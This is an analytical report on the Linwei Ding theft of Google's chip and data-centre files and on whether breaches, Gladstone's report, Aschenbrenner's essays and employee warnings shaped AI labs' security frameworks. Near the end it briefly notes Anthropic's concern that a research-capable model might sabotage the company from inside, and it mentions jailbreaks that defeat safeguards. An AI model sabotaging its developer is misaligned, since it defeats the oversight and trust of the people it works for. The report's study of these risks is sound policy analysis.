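Between May 2022 and May 2023, a Google engineer named Linwei Ding copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers. Google discovered the full extent of the theft in late December 2023, 20 weeks before Google DeepMind published its first safety framework. Google therefore had time to respond to the theft in the framework, but there is little sign that it did. The framework's security measures protect model weights, while Ding took documents on chips, networking and data-centre software.

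### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. The main AI chips in these centres are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Google buys from another company, and tensor processing units (TPUs), which it designs itself. Google connects thousands of chips into a supercomputer that can train a large model. Ding's job was mainly to make the GPUs work efficiently.

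The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the stolen trade secrets into seven categories. Three concern TPUs, from the chip's internal specifications to the software that divides work among thousands of chips. Two concern Google's GPU machines and their software, and two concern the SmartNIC, a network card that moves data quickly between machines.

None of the categories includes model weights. Ding's job also gave him access to confidential information about the AI models running in the data centres, but the charges do not concern that information.

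The files were still valuable. Google meant some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and to reduce its dependence on the chipmaker Nvidia, according to a Reuters story in The Standard. Prosecutors told the jury that the documents let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026).

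Published file counts vary because the government's count grew. Prosecutors alleged more than 500 files in 2024 and more than 1,000 in 2025. By the trial, they counted 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors classed only 105 of the documents, about 8%, as trade secrets.

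### How he copied the files

Ding copied the contents of internal documents into Apple Notes on his Google laptop, converted the notes to PDF files, and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. The uploads began on 21 May 2022 and ended on 2 May 2023. Some reports give April 2023 as the end date because the charges cover only 1 June 2022 to 17 April 2023.

Google monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network. According to the indictment, Ding's method helped him evade immediate detection, probably because a PDF made from notes no longer looks like the original document.

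The small size of the files would also have helped Ding avoid detection. At a generous one megabyte per page, 14,000 pages come to 14 gigabytes, or about 40 megabytes a day over the year of uploads. At that rate, copying a terabyte of model weights would take almost 70 years. An alarm for unusually large transfers may therefore protect weights well but miss a theft like Ding's.

While he was copying the files, Ding was working with two Chinese companies without telling Google. In June 2022, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young company in Beijing, offered to make him chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent almost five months in China from October 2022 and helped Rongshu raise money. By the end of May 2023, he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. One Zhisuan document referred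 to the founders' experience with Google's platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

### How Google found out

At first, Google noticed only a later, smaller set of uploads. On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. Google detected this, and one of its investigators questioned him on 8 December. Ding said he had wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave Google. He signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all copies of Google's non-public information, but he did not mention the earlier uploads or his two companies.

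The statement was false because he still had the earlier files in his first account. According to trial evidence described in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, which must have been after he signed the statement.

Google learned on about 29 December that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It suspended his network access, locked his laptop and searched his past network activity, which revealed the year of uploads. Investigators also watched video from the entrance to his building. It showed another employee scanning Ding's badge to make it look as if he was at work while he was in China, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024).

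Google had safeguards against this kind of deception. Its software compared where employees scanned their badges with where they logged in, and alerted the security team when the two did not match. Google also automatically restricted network access for staff travelling to China. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) describes both safeguards but does not explain why they failed to expose Ding sooner.

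The records that proved the theft had been in Google's logs since 2022, but the company had not recognised what they meant. If Google had searched Ding's full upload history on 8 December, it would probably have discovered the theft three weeks earlier, before he downloaded the files.

Google then acted quickly. It referred the case to the FBI after an internal investigation, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). Agents searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

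### From indictment to conviction

The first indictment had four counts of trade secret theft, covering two generations of TPU, Google's GPU systems and its software for managing clusters of chips. In February 2025, prosecutors replaced it with a fourteen-count indictment, which charged Ding with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of trade secret.

| Date | What happened | Theft counts | Espionage counts |
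|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March 2024 | A grand jury indicted Ding | 4 | 0 |
| 4 February 2025 | A grand jury returned the superseding indictment | 7 | 7 |
| 29 January 2026 | A jury convicted him on every count | 7 | 7 |
| 29 June 2026 | The judge refused an acquittal or new trial for theft | 7 | Decision postponed |
| 20 August 2026 | The judge acquitted him of economic espionage | 7 | 0 |
| 1 September 2026 | The judge sentenced him | 7 | 0 |

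The main dispute about theft at the trial was whether Google had protected the documents well enough. Information legally counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Ding's lawyers argued that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, and that Google labelled confidential material incoherently. Prosecutors described guards, cameras, two-factor authentication, training and logs, and said that only employees whose work related to the trade secrets could access them.

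Both sides may have been right about access, because the defence was talking about "many" of the documents, and more than nine in ten of those Ding copied were not among the 105 that the government called trade secrets. The jury convicted him after three hours, so it evidently found Google's security measures reasonable. Measures can be reasonable under trade secret law and still be too weak to stop a determined employee, and Google's did not stop Ding.

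### Why the judge rejected the espionage convictions

Theft of trade secrets and economic espionage can involve the same act of copying but require different intentions. To prove theft, prosecutors must show that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew or intended that the owner would suffer harm. Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government, a body it controls or one of its agents. Someone who steals secrets for a private Chinese company therefore commits theft of trade secrets, but commits economic espionage only if they also intend or know that the offence will benefit the Chinese state.

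| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Who must stand to benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, a body it controls or its agent |
| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |
| Maximum fine per count | $250,000 | $5 million |

Before the trial, Ding argued that espionage requires a foreign government to sponsor or coordinate it. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this because the law contains no such requirement, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors therefore did not have to show that China had ordered the theft, and the case depended on what Ding intended or knew when he took the files.

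Most of the evidence about the Chinese government came from late 2023. In November, Ding circulated a presentation that cited Chinese policies on AI. In December, he prepared an application to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, saying that his product would help China to have computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". A Zhisuan memo from the same month set out plans to sell to government agencies and universities. Prosecutors also argued that he wanted to help two state-controlled organisations with an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

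But by then, the thefts named in the charges had been over for months. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. The prosecutors replied that a jury could reasonably find that Ding had planned since May 2022 to work with Chinese state bodies. They also argued that his download in December 2023 was part of the same continuing crime, so his intentions at that time counted too. Chhabria answered that they had never told the jury the download was itself a theft.

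The judge acquitted Ding of economic espionage on 20 August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as writing that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in it. According to the judge, the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The judge also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

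An acquittal after a guilty verdict means no reasonable jury could have convicted on the evidence. It does not prove that Ding never thought of helping the Chinese state. Prosecutors can appeal such a ruling, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains, but it is hard to overturn.

The ruling also changes what other AI companies can learn from the case. An FBI official called the January verdict the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI, but that conviction no longer stands. The case is still good evidence that an employee can steal a leading developer's secrets to start a business. It is much weaker evidence that foreign governments recruit such employees, though other cases may show that they do.

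### Sentence, sanctions and appeal

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Chhabria also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

Reports disagree about the fine. Miller put it at $2,500 and attributed the terms of the sentence to the judge, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) put it at $25,000. Miller's attribution makes the lower figure slightly more credible, but the figures differ by a single zero, which could be a typo in either report, and only the written judgment can settle the question. Both amounts are far below the legal maximum of $250,000 per count.

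In October, the US State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities in Ding's business network, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding was appealing his conviction by then, MLex reported in *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### Would the framework have stopped him?

Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, 72 days after the indictment became public. The framework named several influences but did not mention Ding or the theft.

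Google had good reason to keep quiet about the theft, whether or not it influenced the framework. The case was still before the court, and Google was both the victim and a source of evidence. If it had said publicly that Ding's theft exposed weak controls, the defence could have used the statement to argue that the documents were never trade secrets. Google's silence is therefore very little evidence of whether the theft shaped the framework, and the framework's measures are a better guide.

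The framework's security measures would have done almost nothing to stop Ding, because they limit access to model weights. He did not need the weights, and his job authorised him to see confidential information about the data centres.

One measure in Google DeepMind's table comes closer to addressing Ding's method. At the third level above the status quo, developers who can still access the weights may do so only from hardened workstations with extra logging. The framework requires these workstations only for access to weights, but if Google had also required them for reading chip designs, Ding might have been unable to paste the designs' contents into a notes application and upload the result.

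The best argument for a link is that nearly all the measures in the table restrict Google's own staff. A company that had just caught a disloyal engineer might well have focused on insiders, and used what it learned to protect its most valuable files rather than the kind he stole.

But five months before Google discovered Ding's uploads, it had promised the White House that it would detect insider threats. That promise, RAND's advice, the coming Seoul summit and two competitors' frameworks are enough to explain why Google published its framework and why the framework addresses insiders.

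The ten-week gap between the indictment and the framework is little evidence of a link between them, since gaps that short are common even between random dates. Google had also known about the theft since December, so it learned little from the indictment that its own investigation hadn't already found.

The theft and the framework are therefore linked only by timing. Both involve insiders, but that similarity is too general to count as a match, because the framework's measures protect model weights rather than chip secrets and would not have blocked the method Ding used.

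### What protecting such documents would require

RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic secrets fits Ding's case more closely than RAND's work on weights does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts how thieves might obtain such secrets, identified 44 methods and described five levels of protection. The study came out too late to influence the 2024 framework, but it helps in judging what Google would have needed to stop Ding.

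The study applies only loosely to the stolen files. It covers methods for training models, improving them after training and running them efficiently. It excludes computing power, so TPU designs fall largely outside its scope, though some of the software that coordinates thousands of chips is closer to its subject. But the files were confidential documents that many engineers needed for their work, so they create the same difficulties for a security team as the methods the study covers.

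The study lists six properties that affect how easily a secret leaks or how much a thief gains from it. These properties help explain why Ding's files were vulnerable.

| Property | Why it matters | Ding's files |
|---|---|---|
| Size and complexity | People can memorise or pass on a simple idea | Too long to memorise, but small as computer files |
| Access | More people who know a secret means more possible leaks | Many employees could open at least some of them |
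| Medium | The form of a secret determines how thieves can take it | Written documents, which he could copy on his work laptop |
| Observability | Outsiders can sometimes infer a method from a product | Customers could rent TPUs, but could not read the internal specifications |
| Transferability | A method that works on many systems is worth more | TPU designs need a chip manufacturer, while GPU software needs chips that companies can buy |
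| Shelf life | Some secrets soon become outdated | Designs for newer TPUs would probably stay valuable for longer |

The first two levels of protection are ordinary good practice. The third adds formal data classification, an insider threat programme, separate network segments and checks on suppliers. At the fourth and fifth levels, staff may have to work in isolated facilities shielded against stray electronic signals, undergo vetting to government standards and accept limits on travel and communication. The researchers thought companies could probably reach the third level without greatly changing how they operate, but might need government help with the highest two.

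Google already had parts of the third level, since it restricted sensitive documents by job and analysed staff activity for signs of risk. If the defence was right about Google's labels, the company was weaker at classifying documents. Clearer labels might have led Google to restrict more documents and to treat uploads of their contents as more suspicious, but they would not have kept Ding from reading what he needed for his job.

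Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider compartmentalisation the most important principle for protecting such secrets. It gives each employee access to only a narrow part of the whole. Ding worked mainly on GPU software, but three of the seven categories of secrets he stole concerned TPUs. Stricter compartments might have kept the TPU designs from him, although he could still have taken the GPU documents. They would also have slowed some legitimate work, because engineers who write data-centre software often need to know how the hardware behaves.

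Researchers can use a model without downloading its weights, but engineers have to read a design document to use it, and anyone who can read it can photograph the screen or remember the important parts. Blocking Apple Notes would have stopped the method Ding used, but he could still have copied the information in one of these slower ways.

Many of the risks are also human. The experts rated threats from spies, careless staff and weak internal procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Ding's case fits this well. He used his own access, ordinary office software and a colleague willing to scan a badge, and did no advanced hacking.

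### Did Google change its security outside the framework?

Google could have responded to the theft through its ordinary corporate security, which covers chip designs, without changing its safety framework, which is about dangerous AI models. Without any public announcement, it could have blocked uploads to personal cloud accounts, searched old logs for other employees who had used Ding's method, or stopped relying on a suspect's signed statement that he had deleted everything.

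The court documents describe Google's controls at the time of the theft, but neither they nor the company's comments on the case show what it changed afterwards. Google said it had cooperated with law enforcement, and after the verdict its vice president Lee-Anne Mulholland said it was "grateful to the jury for making sure justice was served".

A Google DeepMind employee wrote in May 2024 that the company already had an insider threat programme, but did not say whether it had changed since December. The framework's April 2026 version, published less than three months after the jury's verdict, deals with insiders more directly. However, its wording points to the EU's code of practice, and by then Google had known about the theft for more than two years.

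Google probably tightened some controls, since its investigators knew exactly how Ding had copied the files and which warnings they had missed. Testimony from its security staff or dated internal rules on personal cloud accounts could show what changed. This evidence could establish that the theft led Google to protect confidential documents better, but we would need separate evidence that it led Google to protect its model weights better.

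## Did public warnings from former employees and commissioned reports move the companies?

Between March and June 2024, a firm working for the US State Department, a researcher OpenAI had dismissed, and a group of current and former employees of AI companies each published a warning about the leading laboratories. US senators soon asked OpenAI how it protected its models from theft and how it treated staff who raised concerns. The warnings had much less visible effect on the companies' safety frameworks, where only one later change to the security text resembles something in a warning, and the company had already planned part of that change.

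### The report for the State Department

The State Department commissioned its study of AI risks from Gladstone AI, a four-person company founded in 2021 to advise officials on AI safety. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* dates the commission to November 2022, while VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* says the work began in October. Both dates precede the LLaMA leak and the breach at OpenAI, so neither incident can have prompted the study.

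The firm's report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), came out on 11 March 2024 and warned that thieves could take the most advanced AI systems from poorly secured American laboratories and use them as weapons against the United States. It blamed competition for pushing companies to invest in capabilities at the expense of safety and security. Harris, Harris and Beall had spoken to more than 200 people over thirteen months, including officials from the US, Britain and Canada, cloud providers, security experts, and "formal and informal contacts" at the laboratories. The State Department did not endorse the report, and a notice on the first page says that the views are the authors' own.

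Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, quotes a co-author who said the level of concern among laboratory staff "is difficult to overstate". The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone had found minimal security measures and cavalier attitudes, and had heard of people running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision.

These stories passed from anonymous staff to Gladstone and then to journalists, so outsiders cannot tell how common such habits were. The report's summary doesn't say how many of the 200 people worked at a laboratory, and its sentence about theft cites only an earlier study by the same three authors. Gladstone also makes its living advising governments on AI risk. But its general complaint is believable, because RAND's interviews led to a similar conclusion.

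Gladstone addressed its recommendations to governments. It wanted interim safety and security rules, export controls on the AI supply chain, and a new federal agency with the power to license AI development. It also proposed criminal and civil liability for AI companies and an international agency to monitor compliance. Gladstone compared possible rules by their "breakout timeline", the time someone would need to train a system from scratch that matched the best existing one. Its example was a set of rules that would keep this at 18 months or more for a model like GPT-4. Such rules depend on good security, since someone who steals the weights doesn't have to train anything, but the summary leaves the details of that security to future standards.

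### The security chapter of "Situational Awareness"

On 4 June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed in April, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. In its security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, he claimed that the leading laboratories were "basically handing the key secrets" for artificial general intelligence to the Chinese Communist Party.

He was more worried about algorithmic secrets than about the weights of existing models. He wrote that stealing GPT-4 would not do much for China. Weights would become far more important once a model could do AI research by itself, because a thief could run many copies of it and quickly catch up. Companies had to start preparing because the necessary data centres and hardware would take years to develop. They also had to protect their algorithmic secrets immediately, because they were already inventing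 the methods behind future models.

Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms improve efficiency by about half an order of magnitude (3.2 times) a year, or tenfold over two years. On this estimate, a rival that stole two years of unpublished methods would gain as much as if it had ten times the computing power.

He thought companies could reach a decent standard by copying secretive trading firms and telling only the few dozen people who needed them the details of each breakthrough. Protection against a determined state would require much more:

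- data centres with no outside connection, guarded like military bases
- research in rooms built for classified work, by staff with security clearances
- approval from several people before anyone runs code
- frequent test attacks by the National Security Agency

Aschenbrenner expected critics to say that strict security measures would slow research. A single company that accepted a 10% slowdown might lose ground to its competitors. But he argued that if every American company accepted it, the country would keep most of its progress and stop leaking it. If he is right about these incentives, companies will not voluntarily adopt the strictest measures, however persuasive the warning.

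Aschenbrenner's evidence was mixed. The indictment of Linwei Ding showed that an engineer could get files out of Google with ordinary office software. Aschenbrenner treated the case as a sign of wider Chinese espionage, "probably just the tip of the iceberg", but in 2026 the judge acquitted Ding of economic espionage. Aschenbrenner also took Google DeepMind's description of itself as Level 0 to mean it had only the most basic protection, but less than three weeks earlier a DeepMind employee had written that the framework omitted many measures because the company already had them.

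The chapter also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called American AI laboratories "the security equivalent of swiss cheese" and said he assumed China was downloading their research every night. Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. Outsiders can hardly check whether this happened, because a Chinese company that uses a similar method may have stolen it, discovered it independently or hired someone who knew it.

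Aschenbrenner had seen OpenAI's security from the inside, which makes his general criticism more credible than an outsider's, but he also had a dispute with the company and an investment fund to launch. OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois said the company disagreed with many of his claims about its work, according to The Star, but she did not say which ones. Matt Knight, its head of security, defended hiring the best people from anywhere and acknowledged that this "comes with some risks".

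Other critics questioned the reasoning behind the essays. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) thought that the prediction of artificial general intelligence by 2027 depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. If it arrives later, companies have more time to build the strongest protection, though they would still need to stop an employee from doing what Ding did. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that describing AI as a contest between nations makes a dangerous race more likely. That objection is to Aschenbrenner's wider political programme, and a company could accept it and still guard its weights closely.

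### The "Right to Warn" letter

On the day Aschenbrenner's essays were published, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies released *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI.

The letter does not mention theft, espionage or model weights. It comes closest when it complains that companies keep information about "the adequacy of their protective measures" to themselves, and even that phrase could refer to any kind of safeguard. The signatories wanted companies to:

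- stop using agreements that forbid former staff to criticise them over risks
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- support open criticism, as long as trade secrets stay protected
- refrain from punishing staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

The anonymous channel could improve security indirectly, because an employee who found the weights badly protected could tell the board without being identified. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, said he received an official warning for sending the board his memo. The last demand could make secrets harder to protect, because it would let employees decide in some cases to make confidential material public. The signatories tried to limit this risk by asking staff to use a proper internal process first, where one existed, and to avoid releasing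 secrets unnecessarily.

One of them, William Saunders, attached the letter to his Senate testimony that September. Saunders (2024) said he had resigned from OpenAI because he lost faith that the company would make responsible decisions on its own. He supported independent oversight and legal transparency requirements.

### What senators asked and what OpenAI answered

On 22 July 2024, five US senators sent twelve questions to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024). They asked, among other things, how the company would stop "malicious actors or foreign adversaries" from stealing a model, research or intellectual property. A footnote to that question cites the New York Times story about the 2023 breach, which explicitly links the breach to an official inquiry, although an inquiry does not oblige a company to change anything.

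OpenAI replied on 31 July. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) quoted parts of the reply in a further letter to Altman. In *AI #76*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the reply with the senators' questions one by one.

| Question | OpenAI's answer | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| How does it prevent theft? | Restricted access, technical controls and policies; it also mentioned Paul Nakasone's appointment, research grants and closing hostile accounts | Mowshowitz |
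| Have employees raised concerns about cybersecurity? | No answer | Mowshowitz |
| How can employees raise concerns? | Through an anonymous "Integrity Line", introduced in March 2024, and other routes in the staff handbook | Warren and Trahan |
| Will it enforce agreements not to criticise the company? | No, unless the agreement binds both sides | Mowshowitz |
| Will it drop other possible penalties, such as barring critics from selling their shares? | No direct answer | Mowshowitz |

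OpenAI's silence about employees' concerns is odd, because Bourgeois had told the Times earlier that month that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of OpenAI, found the amount of "not answering" impressive, but conceded that senators cannot force a company to answer such a letter.

OpenAI's reply to the senators is poor evidence that public pressure changed its security. Nakasone had joined the board in June, before the senators wrote, and Mowshowitz's account describes the other measures too vaguely to date them. Before the "Right to Warn" letter, OpenAI already had its anonymous hotline and had voided its non-disparagement agreements in May. The letter may have encouraged OpenAI to send staff a further notice and update its documents in July.

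Other members of Congress focused on whether employees could speak freely. On 1 August, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, asked how many requests to disclose information to federal authorities OpenAI had received from employees since 2023. Bourgeois responded that the company's policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). A week later, Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board and whether the company had punished anyone who used it. The answers would be much better evidence than the policy of whether an employee could safely report a security problem.

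### Would a theft have done much harm in 2024?

People with sharply opposing views on security agreed that the theft of 2024's models would not have caused a catastrophe. In June 2024, Daniela Amodei was asked whether Anthropic's latest technology could do great harm in other hands. She said "No, probably not", and called the possibility that it might later help a bad actor "really speculative". Aschenbrenner, who wanted far stricter security, said much the same about GPT-4. The Star cited studies from the previous year by OpenAI, Anthropic and others that found AI was not significantly more dangerous than search engines.

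Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, thought China might soon overtake the US in AI. If he was right, Chinese developers had less to gain from stealing American models, though criminals or smaller states might still want them. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, argued that even unlikely disasters deserve serious attention if the harm would be large enough.

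Companies' decisions depended more on how long protection takes to build. If a company needs three years to secure its weights against a state, and expects to have a dangerous model in three years, it has to start while its current model is still fairly harmless. So although Amodei's answer was a reason to be calm about a theft in 2024, it did not justify delaying the work.

Anthropic's assessment changed within a year. In May 2025, it applied its ASL-3 protections to its new model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this. By February 2026, it was recommending that the whole industry protect some models that were more dangerous with security at roughly RAND's SL4.

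### Traces in the later frameworks

Anthropic revised its framework in October 2024, and Google DeepMind revised its own in February 2025. Neither company mentioned any of the warnings in the general reasons it gave, so any evidence that the warnings influenced them has to come from the measures in the revised frameworks.

| Warning and demand | Closest change in a later framework | Link |
|---|---|---|
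| Gladstone: binding rules and a licensing agency | None, since a company cannot license itself | Timing only |
| *Situational Awareness*: security against states | None at Anthropic, whose 2024 summary of ASL-3 mentions only non-state attackers | Timing only |
| *Situational Awareness*: protect models that can automate AI research | Google DeepMind recommends especially high security for such models | Weak matching link |
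| "Right to Warn": protect employees who speak out | None on theft, which the letter does not discuss | Timing only |

Anthropic's revision went against Aschenbrenner's main demand, because its summary of ASL-3 dropped the 2023 wording about states.

Google DeepMind's later policy matches Aschenbrenner's warning more closely. He wrote that the theft of a model able to automate AI research was perhaps the scenario that worried him most, and eight months later the company singled out such models for stronger protection. The company very probably knew of his essay, which discusses its framework. But in May 2024, 18 days before the essay came out, it had already listed matching security levels to thresholds as future work, so the essay could at most have influenced which levels it chose.

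Aschenbrenner also took many of his ideas from others. RAND's report, published five days before his essay, had already recommended isolated networks, approval by several people and government help, and he called it the best public resource on the subject. If a later framework contains one of these measures, the measure more likely came from RAND than from him. His emphasis on algorithmic secrets was more distinctive, but OpenAI had already promised in December 2023 to protect them.

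The warnings are easier to trace in public debate. Warren and Trahan cited the employees' letter in their questions to OpenAI. When the White House called for better security at AI laboratories in its 2025 AI Action Plan, a LawAI commentary credited Aschenbrenner with pointing out the problem, but that does not show that the White House relied on him. War on the Rocks (2025) cited a follow-up report by Gladstone as evidence of weak security and repeated Andreessen's comparison to Swiss cheese, for which he had cited no evidence.

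## What reasons do companies give for revising their security commitments?

Developers have revised their safety frameworks many times since October 2024, and they usually give reasons. Anthropic, which keeps a detailed public record, has cited better knowledge of the risks, experience with earlier versions and the behaviour of competitors. It gave some of these reasons for reducing its security commitments. It has never cited a breach, leak or prosecution. The LLaMA leak, the OpenAI breach and the charges against Linwei Ding were all public by the time of its first revision, so it could have cited any of them without revealing a secret.

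### What the companies recorded

The table lists the main revisions that affected security, with the reasons that Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave for them.

| Revision | Date | Change to security | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | ASL-3 sets goals instead of listing detailed controls; ASL-2 no longer covers distillation (training a copy on a model's answers) | Flexibility as knowledge improves; models at ASL-2 are not yet dangerous enough |
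| Google DeepMind, second version | 4 February 2025 | Recommends a security level for each threshold | Wider research, and a need to find where theft would be most dangerous |
| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Specifies more thresholds that need protection beyond ASL-3 | Clarity |
| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 no longer covers insiders who can get access to the weights | Such thefts add little to the risks that ASL-3 addresses |
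| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Protection against states becomes a recommendation for the whole industry | One company cannot promise it alone |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Raises the recommended level for several thresholds; covers tampering with weights as well as theft | Protection against non-state attackers and insiders |
| Anthropic 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Allows the company to show full risk reports to fewer employees | Very sensitive information, and the company's growth |

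Anthropic also published versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 in April and May 2026. They clarified two capability thresholds and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, more say over outside reviews. They did not change the security measures.

Anthropic attributed its October 2024 revision to a year of lessons, which it listed in an accompanying update. It had found four small departures from its policy, all involving tests of what its models could do, such as finishing one round three days late. The company drew two lessons, neither of them from a theft: it needed more flexible rules and a better way to track whether it was following them.

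In the same update, Anthropic described the security controls it planned for ASL-3, including decoy files that look like model weights and regular searches of its offices for surveillance equipment. It called these descriptions non-binding, although many of the controls were already in place. The controls had been part of the policy in 2023, so the revision made the company's promise less specific, though it explained its plans in more detail.

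Google DeepMind explains its revisions more briefly. In February 2025 it mentioned talks with experts in industry, academia and government, and its experience of applying the framework to models such as Gemini 2.0. In the September 2025 version, Google said the framework was based on "early and evolving research" and that it would revise the framework with experience. In April 2026, Google added that it tries to learn from incidents in the risk areas the framework covers, and uses what it learns to improve its policies. An incident could therefore influence security, but Google did not connect any particular incident to its new recommendations.

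OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, citing the growing capabilities of its models. It presented its next framework, dated May 2026, as a way to comply with the law.

### Stronger models, stronger protection

Anthropic's move to ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is the best evidence that rising capabilities lead to better security. The company was following a rule it had set in advance, which applied whether or not a theft had occurred.

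The danger was still uncertain nine months later. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial that the company had supported gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

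The capabilities of Anthropic's models explain when it applied ASL-3, but not everything in the standard. Anthropic first had to decide which attackers the standard should stop, and that decision could reflect RAND's research, a past breach or the cost of the measures. Anthropic was still revising the decision in the month it put the standard into effect.

### Why Anthropic excluded some insiders

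The 2024 version of ASL-3 covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that attack many targets with standard methods. It excluded states that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with resources like a state's, and "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

In version 2.2, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all "sophisticated" insiders, whether or not they had ties to a state. It defined them by their access, so an employee needs no special skill to count as one.

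| | Basic insider | Sophisticated insider |
|---|---|---|
| Access to systems that process the weights | None | Permanent, or temporary on request |
| Covered by ASL-3 | Yes | No |

An employee whose job allows access to the weights might copy them with ordinary office software, much as Ding copied chip files. Under this definition, that employee is a sophisticated insider, so ASL-3 does not require protection against the theft. The exclusion thus covers the employees who could most easily take the weights. Anthropic still promised strong controls against basic insiders and said it would improve its protection as it prepared for higher security levels.

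Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two dangers that ASL-3 addresses. The first is that a model could help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic argued that this danger requires many people to have a model without safeguards, and that they would be more likely to get one through a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards, than through theft. Few employees could steal the model, so Anthropic thought they added little to the risk. The second danger is that a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic was mainly worried that such a model might sabotage the company from inside, which does not require theft.

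In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, the AI safety researcher disagreed with both arguments. He pointed out that someone with no interest in weapons may steal a model because it is valuable, and that it may then spread widely. In the second case, he argued, a less careful company or a hostile state could use the stolen model to speed up its own AI research. He also objected that ASL-3 has to be sufficient for every model up to the ASL-4 threshold. A standard adequate for the weakest of these models may not be adequate for the strongest.

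Greenblatt has the better argument on weapons. Anthropic counted the people who could steal the model, but the danger depends on how many people end up with it. After one person leaked LLaMA, anyone who could download a torrent could get it. Anthropic's comparison with jailbreaks is stronger. If outsiders can easily defeat the safeguards on a public model, stopping a rare theft reduces the total risk only slightly. But the company cannot recall stolen weights, whereas it can fix a jailbreak once it finds one.

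The revision is strong evidence that Ding's case did not lead Anthropic to demand more protection against insiders. Prosecutors had charged Ding fourteen months earlier, so Anthropic surely knew of the case, yet it narrowed the insider part of its standard. It may have strengthened its internal controls at the same time, but if so, it did not commit to them.

### Lessons from putting ASL-3 into practice

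Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his personal account of what the company had learned, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that the old policy had led to "a concerted effort" on security across the company. Anthropic built up its security staff faster and paid more attention to protecting weights. He thought the additional staff were clearly good, but was less sure about the focus on weights.

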